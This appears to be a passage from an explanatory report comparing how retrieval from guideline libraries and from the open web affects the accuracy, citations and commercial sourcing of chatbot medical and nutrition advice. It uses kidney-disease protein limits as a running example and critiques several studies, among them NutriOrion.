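| Passage supporting a required fact | GPT-4o, facts covered without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1 8B, facts covered without → with retrieval |
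|---|---|---|
| Found and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Found but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not found | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

The difference between the top two rows is weak evidence that citing a passage helps, because a model that includes a fact is also more likely to cite a source for it. The bottom row is more informative because the model's behavior didn't affect which facts were missing from the passages. Llama left out some of those missing facts even though it had included them when answering without passages. Apparently, giving a small model 16 passages on the wrong points can make it omit facts it would otherwise include.

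#### Improving the search

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the search in two ways. They used the model's unaided answer, with its reasoning, as the search query, because that answer contains more medical terms than the question. They also trained a small model on the experts' judgements to discard irrelevant passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, compared with no retrieval, on five sets of medical questions and on difficult cases published in the journal *JAMA*.

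| Model | Questions, ordinary search | Questions, improved search | Cases, ordinary search | Cases, improved search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

The improved search beat the ordinary one for all nine models in the study, including five not listed here. But the two strongest models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, did no better with it than they did unaided. GPT-5.4 still lost one point, which could be chance, but its losses with the ordinary search were too large to be chance.

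A little algebra explains why strong models gain less. Let a be a model's accuracy unaided, g its accuracy when a useful passage arrives, and b its accuracy when only useless ones do. If useful passages arrive for a share h of the questions, retrieval helps when:

h × g + (1 − h) × b > a, or h > (a − b) / (g − b)

Suppose a weak model scores 60% unaided, 75% with useful passages and 55% with useless ones. Retrieval raises its score only if the search finds useful passages for more than a quarter of questions. For a strong model that scores 90%, 93% and 84% under the same conditions, the search must succeed on more than two-thirds. These numbers are invented, but in general a model that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from a good passage and more to lose from a bad one.

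These results are compatible with the hepatitis studies. The benchmarks mostly test established medicine, which a strong model learned in training, whereas the new WHO guideline contained advice that GPT-4 could not have learned. A current model has probably also learned KDIGO's protein figures, which date from 2024. Retrieving them would then help only if having them in context made the model more likely to apply them to a user who mentions the gym, which the benchmarks don't test.

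Searching with the model's own draft is particularly risky when the draft repeats peer advice. In one of the *JAMA* cases, a child had ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection, but the model's draft favoured a different infection, so the search returned evidence about the wrong disease. If a draft answer to the kidney question recommends a gram per pound, the software will likewise search for text about lifters.

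### Citations that don't support the answer

Readers may not be able to catch such mistakes by checking the sources. In the ordinary retrieval test, fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited contained any of the facts the question required (41% for GPT-4o and 43% for Llama). The models also gave references that did not come from the search, which made up 11% of GPT-4o's references and 35% of Llama's. When the researchers looked for a sample of these, they could not confirm the existence of 13% of GPT-4o's and 77% of Llama's.

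A real source can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. In one answer, GPT-4o described 400 milligrams as the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose. The study measured how the body processes the drug, not which dose is safe. A model could make the same error with protein by citing a real trial in which healthy lifters ate 2.2 grams per kilogram as evidence that that amount is safe for people with damaged kidneys.

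Statements with irrelevant citations were less likely to be correct, mainly for the smaller model, Llama. Its statements were factually correct 94% of the time when they cited a relevant passage and 85% when they cited an irrelevant one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 97% and 95%. The judges agreed only moderately about which statements were factual, so small differences like GPT-4o's mean little.

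### Searching the open web

The retrieval discussed so far draws on libraries of professional or reference text. A chatbot that searches the web can also retrieve the blogs and commercial pages that fine-tuning was supposed to counteract. It may retrieve forum threads too, and Reddit's agreements with Google and OpenAI make its posts easier to obtain.

Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) describes 540 queries to six chatbots about whether stem cells help with Alzheimer's disease, autism or cerebral palsy. Researchers ran the queries from five cities in Canada, the United States, Britain and France. Of the 5,025 links in the answers, 23.4% led to businesses that sell treatments.

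| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

Research institutions supplied 49.1% of all links, news media 11.9%, community organisations 9.7%, and governments and other public bodies 3.7%. Together with the clinics, these categories cover about 98% of the links, so forums supplied at most about 2%, unless the researchers counted them under another heading. On this topic, web search returned far more marketing than peer advice. Similarly, the searches of training text found more commercial pages than patient forums behind disputed health claims.

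Sellers can also write pages for search engines to find. About 17% of the for-profit links, or roughly 200, led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that is unrelated to stem cells. That is slightly more links than all governments and public bodies received. The researchers believe these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. A shop that sells protein powder could do the same with a page about kidney disease.

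The study counted sources, so a link to a clinic counted even if the chatbot warned that the clinic's treatment was unproven. The questions were also about a field where clinics advertise heavily. Still, the range from 0.8% to 53% suggests that companies have a good deal of control over which pages their chatbots cite. If the web determined the mix of sources, it should have been more similar across the six chatbots.

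#### A guideline library against web search

Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement*, wrote 30 questions about heart-healthy eating and asked each one three times. They tested Llama 3 70B with and without a closed library of about 15,000 words from the American Heart Association, alongside GPT-4o and Perplexity, which searches the web before answering.

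| Average score | Llama 3 with library | Llama 3 alone | GPT-4o | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate (0–1) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Potentially harmful (0–1) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Consistent when asked again (0–1) | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| US school grade needed to read it | 11.1 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

In one example of open search, Perplexity answered a question about high-protein snacks by citing a runner's blog, three commercial websites and eight local pages on Yelp, a customer review site. It cited nothing from the heart association, although the researchers had asked it to. When they asked about sodium three times, it gave limits of 1,500, 2,000 and 2,300 milligrams a day.

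The comparison between Llama 3 with and without the library is the fairest, and the gain in appropriate answers is large. The comparison with Perplexity is weaker evidence about closed and open search, because the two systems use different models and only the library version had a sample answer to imitate. It was also told to refer the user to a dietitian or doctor if the library didn't contain the answer. The researchers rated the answers themselves, and they counted some advice that was merely inflexible, such as eating three meals and two snacks a day, as harmful. The library version's advantage on harm was statistically significant only against Llama 3 without the library.

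The library version got a perfect score for "guideline adherence" in the study, but that score doesn't measure concordance. An answer got full marks if it named a legitimate guideline with a working link, whether or not its advice matched the guideline. Even the library version cited a nonexistent page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in its answer about daily protein.

The library version's answers were also the hardest to read, because they contained long sentences and technical terms from the guideline. They required an eleventh-grade reading level, while health information for the public should be readable at about an eighth-grade level. Even when correct, answers this difficult lack the readability of forum posts.

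### Fitting the advice to the person

A model can retrieve the right guideline, follow it and still give the wrong advice to the person who asked. Giuffrè and colleagues saw this when they gave GPT-4 Turbo 25 invented patients and asked it to list every suitable drug combination and no unsuitable ones. With ten paragraphs of the guideline, it succeeded in 76% of attempts, compared with 24% unaided. But the same set-up had answered about 92% of general questions accurately. The choice of drugs depended on each patient's kidney function, earlier treatment and other medicines, so the model had to combine several recommendations rather than repeat one.

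Diet plans for people with several illnesses pose the same problem. NutriOrion, the system that Wu and colleagues tested on stroke patients' records, divides the work among ten copies of GPT-4o mini with different roles. Some retrieve passages from dietary guidelines, and one looks up the patient's medicines in a US database of drug labels. Guidelines for different illnesses can conflict. For example, the DASH diet for high blood pressure is rich in potassium, which people with kidney disease may have to limit. When guidelines conflict, the system ranks the patient's problems by how severe, urgent and changeable they are.

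Two dietitians rated 30 of NutriOrion's plans. They gave the plans 4.69 out of 5 for agreement with guidelines and found 81% clinically acceptable, but would sign off on only 64%. Their overall rating was 3.87, partly because the plans lacked recipes and cooking instructions. In 37% of the ratings, the dietitian noted that the plan had missed an unsafe food.

A system can score well on following guidelines and still miss unsafe foods, because generally healthy food is sometimes wrong for a particular patient. Wu and colleagues call this the "Healthy Food Trap". Leafy greens suit most stroke patients, but they contain vitamin K, which can interfere with warfarin. NutriOrion retrieved the warnings on drug labels and treated them as firm rules. But some labels warn against foods rich in vitamin K without naming spinach or kale, and in those cases the rule failed to catch spinach. Counting every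 green vegetable as a violation may be too strict, since the main concern is a sudden increase in vitamin K.

The paper's violation rate is uncertain because it reports 12.1%, but its own table lists 23 violations in 132 plans, which is 17.4%. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of retrieval, because the rival systems had the same search tools. It compares ways of organising the work, which made only a modest difference on drug interactions. By the table's counts, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had violations in 22% and 20% of their plans, compared with 17.4% for the paper's system.

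For the person with kidney disease, the equivalent error would be to retrieve KDIGO's figure of 64 grams of protein and build a meal plan around beans, nuts and yoghurt without adding up their protein. A short program could add up the protein in the finished plan and send the plan back to the model if the total exceeds 104 grams.

### Reliability and the choice of library

Judged by the same tests as further training, retrieval does best when guidelines change, as the hepatitis B study suggests. There is less evidence on how it handles new topics, casual phrasing and longer conversations, especially for food. *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans* cites a recent review that found few nutrition studies using retrieval or fine-tuning.

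Success on one topic is weak evidence of success on another, because each strong result depends on a library that researchers built for the questions. The heart association's text contained explicit guidance on 28 of the 30 test questions. A public chatbot's library may not match its users' questions that closely. If it covers heart disease but not kidney disease, the chatbot could retrieve sound advice about lean protein for the 45-year-old but miss the limit.

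Casual phrasing could affect retrieval more than it affects a model working alone, since the wording of a question also determines which passages the software finds. On the open web, "should i be doing a gram of protein per lb" may lead to pages written in the same words, which are mostly about lifting, whereas a closed library can at worst return the wrong professional text. Kim and colleagues found that the search worked better for patients' questions than for exam questions, which is mildly reassuring, but the exam questions also needed more facts from different places. To isolate the effect of phrasing, researchers would have to run the same question through the same search, worded several ways from casual to formal.

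Longer conversations also require deciding when to search again. Suppose the chatbot correctly gives the 104-gram ceiling, and two messages later the user writes that everyone at the gym eats 176 grams and feels great. A search for that sentence without the earlier mention of kidney disease will probably return fitness pages. Including the patient's details in every query should work better. None of the retrieval studies described here tested this or tracked what people went on to eat.

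A closed guideline library should work better than open search when a current guideline answers the question, the library contains it, and the person belongs to the population the guideline covers. The kidney question meets all three conditions. The low error rates of clinical search tools in the Stanford-based test also provide some support, although those tools may differ from general chatbots in other ways. Building such a library requires obtaining the rights, removing old editions and turning the tables into text.

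Narrowing the search does not always improve the answers, though. Accuracy on the *JAMA* cases fell when Kim and colleagues restricted the search to medical reference works or to Wikipedia alone. Only the full mixture of sources helped on every type of question. A difficult diagnosis may depend on an obscure case report, unlike a protein limit, which depends on one paragraph of one guideline.

Some questions have no guideline. If a lifter asks about a supplement that went on sale last month, a closed library will contain nothing about it, and the chatbot should say so. An open search will find many pages about the supplement, but most will probably be from people selling it.
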